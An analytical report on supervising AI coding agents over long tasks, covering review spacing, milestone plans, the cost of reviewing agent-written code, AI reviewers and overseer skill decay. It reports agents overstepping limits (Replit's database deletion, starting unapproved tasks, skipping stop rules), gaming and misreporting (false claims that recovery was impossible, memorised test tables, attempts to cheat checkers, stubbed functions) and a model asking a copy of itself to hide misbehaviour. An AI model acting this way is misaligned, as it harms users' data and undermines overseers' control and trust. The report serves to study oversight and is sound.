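Saving more often can make recovery harder. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) modelled a supercomputer that keeps only its last three saved copies. When it saved about every 100 minutes, there was about a one in 2,600 chance during ten days of work that an error would be found only after all three copies contained it. When saving became faster and the best interval fell to under 35 minutes, that chance rose to about one half, because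 the three copies covered a much shorter period. A developer who reviews more often should therefore keep more old versions.

**Review time that grows with the work** also shortens the best spacing. Suppose a review takes five minutes to set up, plus reading time in proportion to the work. The total reading time is then the same however the developer divides the work, so only the five minutes of set-up count towards C. If there were no set-up time, the best policy would be to check every step. Zhao and colleagues find the same for automatic checks.

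Reading time also limits how much oversight time more reliable agents can save. If the reviewer reads for ten minutes per 3.4 hours of work, a 160-hour task needs nearly eight hours of reading, however reliable the agent is. Under the basic rule, all the reviews for that task took 3.7 hours.

**Clustered failures** change the timing of reviews more than their average spacing. Young assumed random failures but admitted that in practice they "tend to cluster", because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents' failures could cluster. An agent that misreads a failing test edits the wrong file, and the misleading result makes its next diagnosis worse.

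Yan and colleagues found that past mistakes helped predict later ones, both in records of real coding sessions and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks. However, they call the analysis exploratory, and the coding test included only 52 incidents.

The square-root rule still works when failures cluster. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) notes that failures fall halfway through an interval on average, however they are distributed, and the real failures in El-Sayed and Schroeder's study weren't purely random either. But it makes sense to check again sooner after finding a mistake. On some of the Los Alamos systems, failures were 3.7 times as likely in the week after a network failure as in an average week. If an agent's failure rate rose that much after a mistake, the best spacing would fall to 1.8 hours until the risk had passed.

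If one misunderstanding produces five errors and a single correction fixes them all, the developer should count one failure when estimating M. Counting five would make the estimate too short and the reviews too frequent.

### Harm that no later review can repair

Every version of the formula so far assumes that finding a mistake sooner reduces its cost. That isn't true if the agent emails every customer a link to somebody else's account. The harm is the same whether the developer discovers it after one minute or after three hours. If each failure causes an immediate loss L, the cost per hour of work becomes

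C/s + s/(2M) + L/M

The last term doesn't contain s, so it doesn't affect the best spacing. A more reliable agent reduces this term by increasing M, but changing the schedule of later reviews doesn't. The calculated best spacing could be 3.4 hours even if L were large enough to bankrupt the company.

Designers of computer systems have the same difficulty with devices that cannot roll back, which *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* calls the "outside world". A program can return to its last saved state, but it can't undo a printed page. So before the system releases an output, it has to make sure it will never need to undo the work that produced it. The equivalent for an agent is to have a person decide whether the email should go out before it is sent.

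The agent also has to wait for that decision before taking any step that depends on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps working while a request is pending, the rejection may arrive after dependent effects have occurred. For example, while the developer's agent waits for permission to convert the customer database, it shouldn't start moving customers to accounts that rely on the conversion.

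Some actions that look irreversible can be made reversible. Yan and colleagues recount how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. With a tested backup, the loss is the cost of repair, which the spacing formula can handle, but a backup wouldn't help if the agent had published the data.

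The number of approvals for irreversible actions also doesn't follow the square-root rule, because it grows in proportion to the task's length. At the rate in the developer's 40-hour job, approvals would rise from about ten in a 16-hour task to 96 in a 160-hour task, while the best number of periodic reviews rises only from 4.7 to 15. Approvals could therefore make up most of the decisions people make as agents take on longer tasks.

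## Can long tasks be divided into milestones a person can review?

A milestone plan schedules reviews for when the agent has finished something a person can judge. In the spacing formula, every moment is an equally good time for a review. But a developer who checks after exactly 3.4 hours of work may find half the code rewritten and nothing running, and learn very little, when an hour later a test customer might be able to log in.

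### How a milestone plan works

The developer first writes a specification of what the finished system must do and what it will leave out. The agent then studies the existing code and drafts a plan, which the developer corrects and approves before the agent changes anything. Each stage of the plan ends in a product the developer can inspect, such as a working login page, and has acceptance criteria the product must meet. After inspecting it, the developer decides whether to continue, have the agent revise the product, or stop the job.

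One practitioner in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

An acceptance criterion works best if it has a yes-or-no answer. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a planning tool that separates criteria the agent can check itself from those that need a person, such as whether a page is easy to use. For each criterion the agent can check, the plan gives a command to run and the expected result. The tool instructs the agent to leave the others open. The 16 plans that developers made with the tool had 210 criteria, and 49 of them, about a quarter, needed a person to check them.

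These documents are hard to get right the first time. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined nine of their own projects, including software and books, in which they had to approve every stage. An AI reviewer checked the specifications, plans and other documents, and its first review reported a defect serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 cases. Common complaints were unproven technical claims, subjective acceptance criteria, and tests that nobody could run as written. Nobody established how many of these defects were real.

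### Six milestones for the account system

The developer might divide the 40-hour account system like this:

| Milestone | Human-equivalent hours | What the developer sees | What tests cover | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification | 2 | Two pages on what customers can do and what is out of scope | Nothing yet | Whether this is what the company needs |
| 2. Plan | 3 | The design, its assumptions and the alternatives the agent rejected | Assumptions about existing data, such as that no two customers share an email address | Whether the design suits the company |
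| 3. One complete path | 8 | A test customer signing up, logging in and resetting a password | The path works, and expired codes fail | Where the system stores the codes and who can read them |
| 4. All features | 14 | The whole system on a test site | Each feature, and combinations of features | Whether anything is missing, and whether the security code is sound |
| 5. Trial conversion | 9 | A converted copy of the customer database | Customer numbers match, and closed accounts stay closed | A sample of unusual accounts |
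| 6. Launch | 4 | The exact commands, the draft email to customers and a practice restore from the backup | The backup restores correctly | Whether to go ahead, and when |

A person needs to review the plan partly because some relevant facts aren't in the code. One of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had seen a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

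Suppose the developer notices at the third milestone that the reset code is in the page's web address, so it will end up in the server's logs. The developer sends the work back, and the agent has to redo at most eight hours of work. At the fifth milestone, the trial conversion shows that the new system can't read the old passwords, so every customer would have to choose a new one. That breaks a promise in the specification. The developer could go back to the first milestone and change the promise, go back to the second and change the design, or stop the job.

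The sixth review comes before the agent touches the live database or emails anyone. The longest unsupervised stretch is 14 hours, so a developer who wanted a fixed limit of ten hours would have to split the fourth milestone.

A job ten times as long would need about 60 milestones of this size, but it may not have 60 points at which a person could judge the work.

### Work that resists division

METR counts a task as long only if nobody can trivially split it into independent pieces. Longer time horizons therefore reflect progress on work that is harder to divide. If milestones had to be independent pieces, they would be easiest to find in tasks that METR doesn't count as long.

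But milestones don't have to be independent parts that several people could each do without talking to the others. One agent can do the whole task, pausing at points where somebody else can understand the state of the work. The six milestones above depend heavily on each other, since nobody could write the trial conversion without knowing the design. METR's definition is a problem for dividing a task into independent parts, but not for pausing it.

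This is true even of METR's own example of a long task, debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault. The developer can't assign the third fault to a colleague in advance, because nobody knows about it until the agent has fixed the first two. But the agent can pause after each fix, leaving the system running and a note of what it changed, what it ruled out and what it suspects. The developer can then judge whether the fix removed the cause or only hid the symptom. The developer has to define these milestones by a condition, such as "after every fix, or after ten hours without one", instead of listing them beforehand.

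Abdo and Brom's records suggest that long tasks have few independent parts but can be paused. Their workflow put tasks in the same block only if they didn't depend on each other or change the same files. The 581 planned tasks formed 458 blocks, or about 1.3 tasks per block, so few tasks seem to have been independent of their neighbours. A revision of a technical book stopped and restarted over eight rounds in 15 days, and the agent picked up the work from its task lists and logs. But this doesn't prove that a person could have judged the work at each stop.

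Reviewing continuous work at a pause also takes more effort than reviewing an independent part, because the developer must understand the earlier work that the latest work depends on. A fix in the 30th hour of debugging may make sense only to someone who knows about the four failed fixes before it. So reviews would probably take longer as tasks get longer, and by the square-root rule, longer reviews should be further apart. Some work may have very few states that a person can judge. Someone who reads half of a mathematical proof, for example, may not be able to tell whether the other half is possible.

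### Does approving a plan help?

Studies of failed runs suggest that the early milestones matter most. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) attributes the vast majority of failures to requirements that agents left out or misread while planning.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs back to their first fault. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it showed was 67% of the run. In a 40-hour job, that would mean a fault in about hour seven that nobody noticed for another 27 hours of work. The third milestone, at hour 13, would be a chance to find it much sooner. (Most of these runs were far shorter than the developer's job, so the comparison is rough.)

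Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A developer who finds a mistake at a milestone therefore often has to change the plan as well as restore the old code.

Agents benefit from a good plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan was to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. All four models fixed fewer bugs without that plan, but a plan with a step missing was generally worse than no plan. The models were fairly weak by late-2026 standards, so newer agents may depend less on a written plan. But if a bad plan can do more harm than none, approving a plan without reading it is risky.

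Felder and colleagues tested the effect of reviewing plans more closely. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and one with Waypoint. Waypoint displays the agent's assumptions and decisions separately and lets the developer comment on each. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
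|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Implementations that passed all the researchers' tests | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The last row complicates the case for plan review, because another 16 implementations that agents wrote without any plan also passed every test. But the tests missed a lot. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed them all even though it wrote only the server code and left out the web and mobile work it had planned. So closer review helped mostly with things the tests didn't measure, such as a 30-day limit on keeping deleted bookmarks. Waypoint also changed the agent's instructions, so the developers' extra attention may not explain all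 of the difference.

The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended, but they didn't do significantly better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. A clearer plan may therefore increase people's confidence more than their understanding.

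### The plan as a substitute for the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. At least five treated the agent's plan as a proxy for its work when they reviewed the result. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between. The developers rarely watched agents work, perhaps because they mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly.

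An ordinary plan is not a reliable enough guide for reviewing a long task in milestones. In the Waypoint experiment, agents ignored seven of the 18 requests that developers had added to ordinary plans. Six of the seven concerned planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in increments, which are the parts of a plan that make later review possible. A developer who read only the plan would wrongly believe that the agent had made those checks. The sample is small, however.

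### Staged review against review at the end

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which two groups of people supervise the same long task, one with milestones and the other with a single review at the end. No published experiment appears to have done this with work that takes days. The closest study with people is by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, who used a simulated agent and found that checks along the way cut the time for four-minute tasks by 13.5%.

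*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested an automatic checker on much longer tasks. It used 280 chains of 20 requests each, created from the histories of real software projects. Agents built each request on the code they had written for the earlier ones. Without feedback from the checker, ten agents completed an average of 51% of the chains. When the checker told them that a request had failed verification and gave them one chance to repair it, the average rose to 59%.

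A request failed about twice as often when it built on code with an uncorrected mistake. After the mistake was fixed, the next request was no more likely to fail than if there had been no mistake. This is good evidence for checking each stage before building the next.

What the reviewer tells the agent also matters. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. But repairs can break code that worked. Chains with a check after each request were three to nine percentage points more likely to contain a test that passed and later failed, so the developer should rerun the old tests after every correction.

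A human reviewer would miss many of the mistakes that the program caught. If the reviewer found 40% of them, close to the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, and the benefit shrank in proportion, the eight-point gain would fall to about three points. A person who explained each problem might do better. The experiment also had no group that received all its feedback at the end, so it shows that staged checks are better than none, but not that they are better than one thorough final review.

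### Parts that don't fit together

Some mistakes don't appear at any single milestone. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) describes teams of agents that built software from scratch. A typical fault was an account-deletion function that cancelled the user's login but left their messages behind. Login and permission faults and failures that spread from one part to another made up 23% of 1,440 failed checks. One agent could make another agent's correct work useless by breaking an agreement about how two parts should connect.

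Larger programs have more of these connections. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of each feature, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points because a program passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, partly because some large programs divide neatly into separate parts.

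The remedy is to test at each milestone how the parts work together, including with parts built earlier. For the account system, one such test would change a customer's email address while a password reset is pending. Building one complete path first, as the third milestone does, also helps because the page, the server and the database then have to work together before the agent has written most of the code.

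### Drift from the approved plan

Agents may follow a plan less closely as their working memory fills with files and error messages. Liu and colleagues found that when the plan was repeated every five steps, agents violated it less and succeeded more often. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) likewise kept the plan visible throughout the job instead of relying on the agent to remember it.

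Plans and specifications also go out of date. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, who said they compared specifications with code mainly when they completed a change, rather than over time. To address drift within a job, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes requiring the agent to review ambiguities before it carries out a plan, and to review any material changes of approach before it reports its results. This still relies on the agent to notice that its approach has changed.

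An agent can also treat work as approved when it wasn't. In Abdo and Brom's study, an agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, received an ambiguous reply about something else, and took it as consent. It added four tasks to the approved list. An AI reviewer objected that nobody had approved the tasks, but the agent edited them and started them within two minutes.

The same workflow required work to stop whenever a check found a change outside the plan. The coordinating agent recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks, but work stopped in only four of those cases. Although many of the changes were harmless, such as temporary files from a cloud-syncing program, the agent was deciding for itself when to follow the rule. The software around the agent can prevent this by holding the next stage until the developer explicitly approves it, and by requiring new approval if the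 plan changes.

### Early approval and later judgement

A developer who has approved a design may find it harder to see that the design was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approving a plan could have a stronger effect, because rejecting the design later would also mean admitting a mistake. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that they barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen it in the plan.

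The developer could write the acceptance criteria before reading the agent's plan, then judge later milestones against the specification instead of the plan. Alternatively, someone who didn't approve the earlier milestones could review the later ones. None of the studies here tests either remedy on people, but there is some evidence for using a separate AI reviewer. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of checking agents' work and found that an independent AI critic improved coding accuracy more cost-effectively than making the agent pass a check before finishing.

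A critic can point out problems for the agent to fix, but it shouldn't make the final decision about whether the work is finished. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to accept or reject finished code, seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected at least 41% of the correct ones.

### Working for the reviewer

Agents may also learn to satisfy the acceptance criteria without doing the work. One agent in *SpecBench* had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Instead, it produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software tasks, at least one run tried to cheat the checker in 15 of the 20 audited tasks. None of these attempts earned credit, so protecting the tests carefully can work.

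An agent needs to be told what to build, so hiding every criterion would be unfair. SpecBench avoids this problem because its hidden tests only combine the stated requirements in new ways. A developer can similarly state the requirements without revealing which parts will be checked. If the checks are predictable, such as reading the agent's summary and trying the login page, the agent may do those parts well and neglect the rest. The developer could instead wait until the agent has finished the fourth milestone, pick two features at random, and read their code.

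## What reviewing long agent outputs costs and what it misses

Guidance on code inspection has traditionally recommended reading no more than a few hundred lines an hour, because people who read faster miss more. Suppose the developer's new account system comes to 8,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading all of it takes 20 hours, which is half the time a person would need to build the system and four times as long as the agent took. Four half-hour checks would cover only 800 lines.

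Agents already produce far more code than that in a single project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The only engineer supervising was Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns it. Reading the original 535,496 lines of Zig would take over 1,300 hours. Reading the roughly one million lines that the change added would take some 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. A reviewer who compared the two versions line by line would need almost two years.

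The Rust code may be quicker to read than most new code because it follows the original so closely. But even at 2,000 lines an hour, reading it would take about 500 hours. At the same reading speed, a person would need about 40 minutes to read what Claude wrote in one minute at its peak, which was around 1,300 lines.

Sumner estimates that the computing cost about $165,000. At $100 an hour, 2,500 hours of review would have added about $250,000. The total would still have been less than the cost of doing the port by hand, which Sumner estimates would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or about $600,000 at the same rate. But three reviewers would have needed five months to read what the agents wrote in 11 days.

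### What replaced a full reading

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote the discussion up as a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, the translation ran in loops in which one copy of Claude wrote code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once.

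Bun's existing tests gave Sumner the strongest reason to trust the result. They are written in a language that both versions of Bun can run, so the same tests could check whether the new version behaved like the old one. On one Linux system, more than 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running.

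Sumner also read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when the task was to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The correction probably helped far more than an hour of fixing functions one at a time, because it affected everything the agents wrote afterwards.

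The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and then broke, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a line that checks an assumption always runs in Zig, but the similar-looking line in Rust runs only in the version that programmers use for debugging. One of these lines also added a file to a list, so the version that users received stopped adding the file. A person could easily miss that mistake. Another regression should have been much easier to spot, because it came from a size setting with a comment beside it marking the value as a stand-in. That setting cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Both mistakes got past the AI reviewers and the tests.

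In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people found and fixed 39% of silent defects. Someone who did as well on a full reading of Bun would have caught about seven of the 19 regressions, at roughly $34,000 each. That is far too much for a regression like the stray letter at the end of a package name, but it could be cheap for a fault that exposes customers' data. The reader might also have found defects that nobody knows about yet, which would lower the cost per defect.

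*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of a bug report filed within days of the merge, describes another defect: a function that could leave the program pointing at memory it should no longer use. The fault appeared only under particular patterns of use, so ordinary tests were unlikely to trigger it.

Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, except in blocks of code that programmers mark as unsafe. By July, those blocks held about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. A person could read them in about 68 hours, so they are a good place to start. But the faulty function lacked the "unsafe" label it needed, so code that called it looked safe. A reviewer who uses automated checks to decide what to read also has to verify the labels those checks depend on.

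Prisma, a company that runs the port in production, found that it behaved better than the previous version, but says the unsafe code still needs auditing and the translated code still needs review. Anthropic had been using the port in Claude Code since June, and Bun has since included it in a regular release. Much of the human review is therefore happening while people already depend on the code. That may be reasonable for Bun, since the team can issue a fix, but a fix would not help a customer whose data had already leaked.

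### Seventeen million lines in a day

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long, and one person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 21 years to read it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

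They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on a large computer. A second, independently written program took about 28 minutes.

The communities had to establish four things: that the hypothesis is stated correctly, that the 17 million lines compile, that they prove that exact statement, and that every step is valid. Computers did almost all the work on the last three. To confirm that the code proves the right statement, for example, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two programs then compared this file with what Alpöge's code proves.

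People have to judge whether the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can't, but the statement is only a few lines long. It says that any number at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part one half, unless the number is a negative even integer or 1. The definition was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it.

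Even a short statement needs care. The release also proves a more general result about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and Alpöge's code includes its own definitions for that result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these definitions clause by clause. Two of the definitions cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. If they had also covered zeros whose real part is exactly 0, the statements would have been false and unprovable. Leaving out zeros that a definition ought to cover would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of a weaker theorem without any warning.

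People also have to trust the checking programs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's checkers. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. In response, Breitner created a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a false proof. It was among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

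| | Bun port | Riemann proof | Account system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | About 1 million | 17 million | 8,000 |
| Full reading at 400 lines an hour | 2,500 hours | 42,500 hours | 20 hours |
| What a computer can check | Whether the tests pass, and many memory errors | Every step | Whether the tests pass |
| What people must judge | Unsafe code, and behaviour that no test covers | The statement, and whether to trust the checkers | Whether the tests and the specification cover what matters, and the security code |

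The cost of review thus depends less on how much an agent has written than on how much of it a computer can check. The Riemann proof is 17 times as long as the Bun port, yet people had much less left to judge. (Understanding why the proof works is a separate job, which the communities expect mathematicians to take up.)

Most software is more like Bun than the proof, and the account system is harder to check than either. Bun had an old version that showed what the new one should do, and tests built up over years. The developer is asking for something new, so somebody must first decide what counts as correct. A few requirements are precise enough to prove, such as that a reset code works only once, but others are not, such as that customers can easily find the login page. A proof about how reset codes expire also wouldn't cover a server log that records them, unless someone included the log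 in the proof.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the gap between automatic tests and human judgement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to score solutions to real problems from open-source software projects. METR had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written solutions. They said whether they would accept each one and, if not, whether the main reason was that it didn't work, broke other code or was poor quality.

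The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed the tests. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate was, on average, 24 percentage points below the agents' test scores. It also mentions weaker evidence that human ratings of the agents' work are rising more slowly than the test scores.

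Human judgement is also imperfect, and METR adjusts for this. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports the AI results as a percentage of that rate, so an agent whose work the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. The adjustment is sensible but imprecise, because with only 47 changes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

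Not all of the maintainers' rejections were for dangerous faults. Poor code quality may do no immediate harm, although untidy code takes longer to read at the next review. A human contributor could also normally answer objections and try again, and agents newer than those METR tested may do better. Still, the result is a good reason for the developer not to treat a passed test as a finished review.

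Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests included with a change to open-source code are often written to check that particular change, so they may reject another correct solution. For example, a test that checks for the words "Code expired" would fail a page that displays "This code has expired". If the developer makes the agent pass every such test, the agent may spend time matching details that don't matter.

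Research software is even harder to test. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, in which coding agents updated ageing scientific programs and made them faster. Much of the work then shifted from writing code to verifying results, because the agents couldn't judge whether the science was right. Small academic teams often wrote these programs without time to test them properly. Agents could therefore be most useful on software that has nothing like Bun's million checks.

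People at the AI companies still do a lot of this judging. The OpenAI researchers who step in to help agents know their own code and experiments well, and a less experienced supervisor might not recognise that an agent needed help.

### How overseeing agents may wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that experience of this kind may not last. Their central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", extends Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents. Once a machine does the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing, but must still handle the rare, difficult cases, which need the most skill.

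This could take a couple of years for the developer. An agent writes all the login code, and the developer approves it. Then a database conversion fails halfway through in a way the agent can't repair. The developer must now fix a system they wrote none of, and they haven't repaired a database by hand since the agent took over.

A night's sleep may restore a reviewer's attention after a day of approvals, but it won't restore lost skills, such as knowing how to build a login system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an AI's help may never acquire the knowledge needed to oversee the AI. Experts are vulnerable too, particularly just outside their specialty, such as when an experienced programmer has an agent write in an unfamiliar language.

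Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from simpler AI tools:

| Finding that Mitchell and colleagues cite | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Operators lose skill and awareness as a system does more | Bainbridge and later work on automation, before AI agents |
| People had lower brain connectivity when writing essays with a language model | An AI writing aid |
| Users take fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy | ChatGPT and other generative AI |
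| Experienced developers become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" | Coding agents, in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews |
| People find supervising agents "stultifying" or like babysitting | Coding agents, in personal accounts |

The evidence on agents is mostly about how people feel and work, so it doesn't establish that they become worse reviewers over the years. The rise in approvals in *Habituation at the Gate* could reflect fading attention or justified trust instead of lost skill. A stronger test would be to give two groups of developers the same agents for a year, have one group keep writing some code unaided, and then compare how many planted errors each group catches.

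Until someone does that, the claim is a plausible extrapolation. Bainbridge's mechanism seems likely to apply, because agents remove the practice that builds a programmer's skill. OpenAI has seen small signs of this, as its researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. The company knows of no other human support channel that has taken over those questions. It reasonably presents the drop as a sign that agents are useful, but the people who used to answer the questions are presumably getting less practice too.

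Mitchell and colleagues also warn that weak oversight could make agents harder to oversee. Companies often train models on human feedback. If a tired developer approves a plan because it sounds confident, and the company counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident plans that are easy to skim. Those plans make the next developer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in any deployed agent. The loop requires approvals to influence training, so a company could break it by checking approvals against independent evidence of whether the work was right.

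They propose remedies for software makers and for the organisations that use agents. The developer's company might apply some of them like this:

| Remedy | How the company might use it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | The developer writes down how the system should store reset codes before seeing the agent's design | Independent judgement |
| A question before approval | The developer names the assumption that the database conversion depends on | Attention at important moments |
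| Review in batches | The agent presents all its login changes together | Understanding of how the parts fit |
| Shifts and breaks | Two people share the review of a long job | Alertness |
| Work without AI | The developer builds a small feature alone every week | Skill |
| Separate roles | A colleague with nothing to gain from the launch approves it | Willingness to object |

These remedies have drawbacks. Half a day of unaided work each week takes up 10% of the developer's time. With separate roles, the approver may know less about the project. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may also dislike the friction, and they cite early evidence that users tend to prefer systems that let them rely too much on AI. They draw the remedies from research on human-computer interaction and related fields and add a few new ideas of their own, but they do not test whether the whole set makes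 people better at overseeing agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a whole plan as the agent carries it out. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that a person needs the same fading skills to judge them.

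A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that current laws and safety frameworks still require oversight.

The Riemann proof suggests a narrower version of the third objection. Mathematicians could safely lose the skill of checking 17 million lines by hand, since nobody needs it, but they still need to recognise a wrong definition. If computers take over more checking, it would make sense for the developer to let some skills lapse and spend the practice time on those still needed, such as writing a specification and noticing what it leaves out.

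### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

One option is to have AI review the output. In the Bun port, half of the agents in a typical loop were reviewers. Sumner gave them only the changed code, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and told them to assume the code was wrong. Because the reviewers never saw that reasoning, they couldn't be swayed by it, as human reviewers often are.

The reviewers caught mistakes that were hard to see. In one case, the new code began closing a connection through a library, then released the connection's memory before the library had finished using it. The library would have released the same memory a second time, which can crash a program or worse. The code compiled and looked plausible. Tests might have missed the error too, since such errors often depend on timing.

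Sumner reports no comparison with a port done without AI reviewers, so we can't tell how many defects the reviewers prevented. Judging by *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* and Cuadron and Gupta's tests, AI reviewers are more useful for pointing out possible problems than for declaring that there are none.

In the Bun port, the writer and both reviewers were copies of Claude, so they may have been prone to the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of defects and their misses are independent, the pair will miss only 4%. But if 15% of all defects are of a kind the model never recognises, and only the rest of each reviewer's misses are independent, two reviewers will miss about 15.3% and a hundred will still miss 15%.

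Most of the 19 regressions had a similar cause, which is consistent with a shared blind spot, though a human reviewer might well have had the same one. More reviews can still help if the reviewers look for something different. After the merge, Bun's team completed 11 rounds of security review with another Claude tool and dealt with what it found.

The people who checked the Riemann proof had a better form of independence. They used several checkers by different programmers, in different programming languages, in the hope that a bug in one would not be in the others. Some of the checkers also come with a proof of their own reliability. No AI reviewer of ordinary code has anything comparable. (Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code's help, but the verdicts came from the checkers, and other people repeated the work.)

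The developer could have another company's model review the code, which may reduce shared mistakes but won't eliminate them if both companies train on similar material. That model might also be less likely to comply with requests to hide misbehaviour, such as those GPT-5.6 Sol made to another copy of itself. Tests that run the code help more, because their results don't depend on a model's judgment.

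A person can also sample code that the AI reviewers have passed. A random 1% of a million lines is 10,000 lines, which takes 25 hours to read. That is enough to reveal a common kind of mistake, but it has only a 1% chance of including a single disastrous line. Targeted reading is better for finding faults like that. If 300 of the account system's 8,000 lines handle reset codes, the developer can read all 300 in 45 minutes.

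## Does waiting for approval protect better than reading logs?

Reading the 300 lines that handle reset codes protects customers only if the developer does it before the page goes live. Synchronous approval also lets the developer stop a bad email before it goes to every customer, since asynchronous review happens after the email is sent.

Approval therefore has an obvious advantage, but the agent has to wait for it, and it works only if the person reads the request.

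| | Approval beforehand | Log review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
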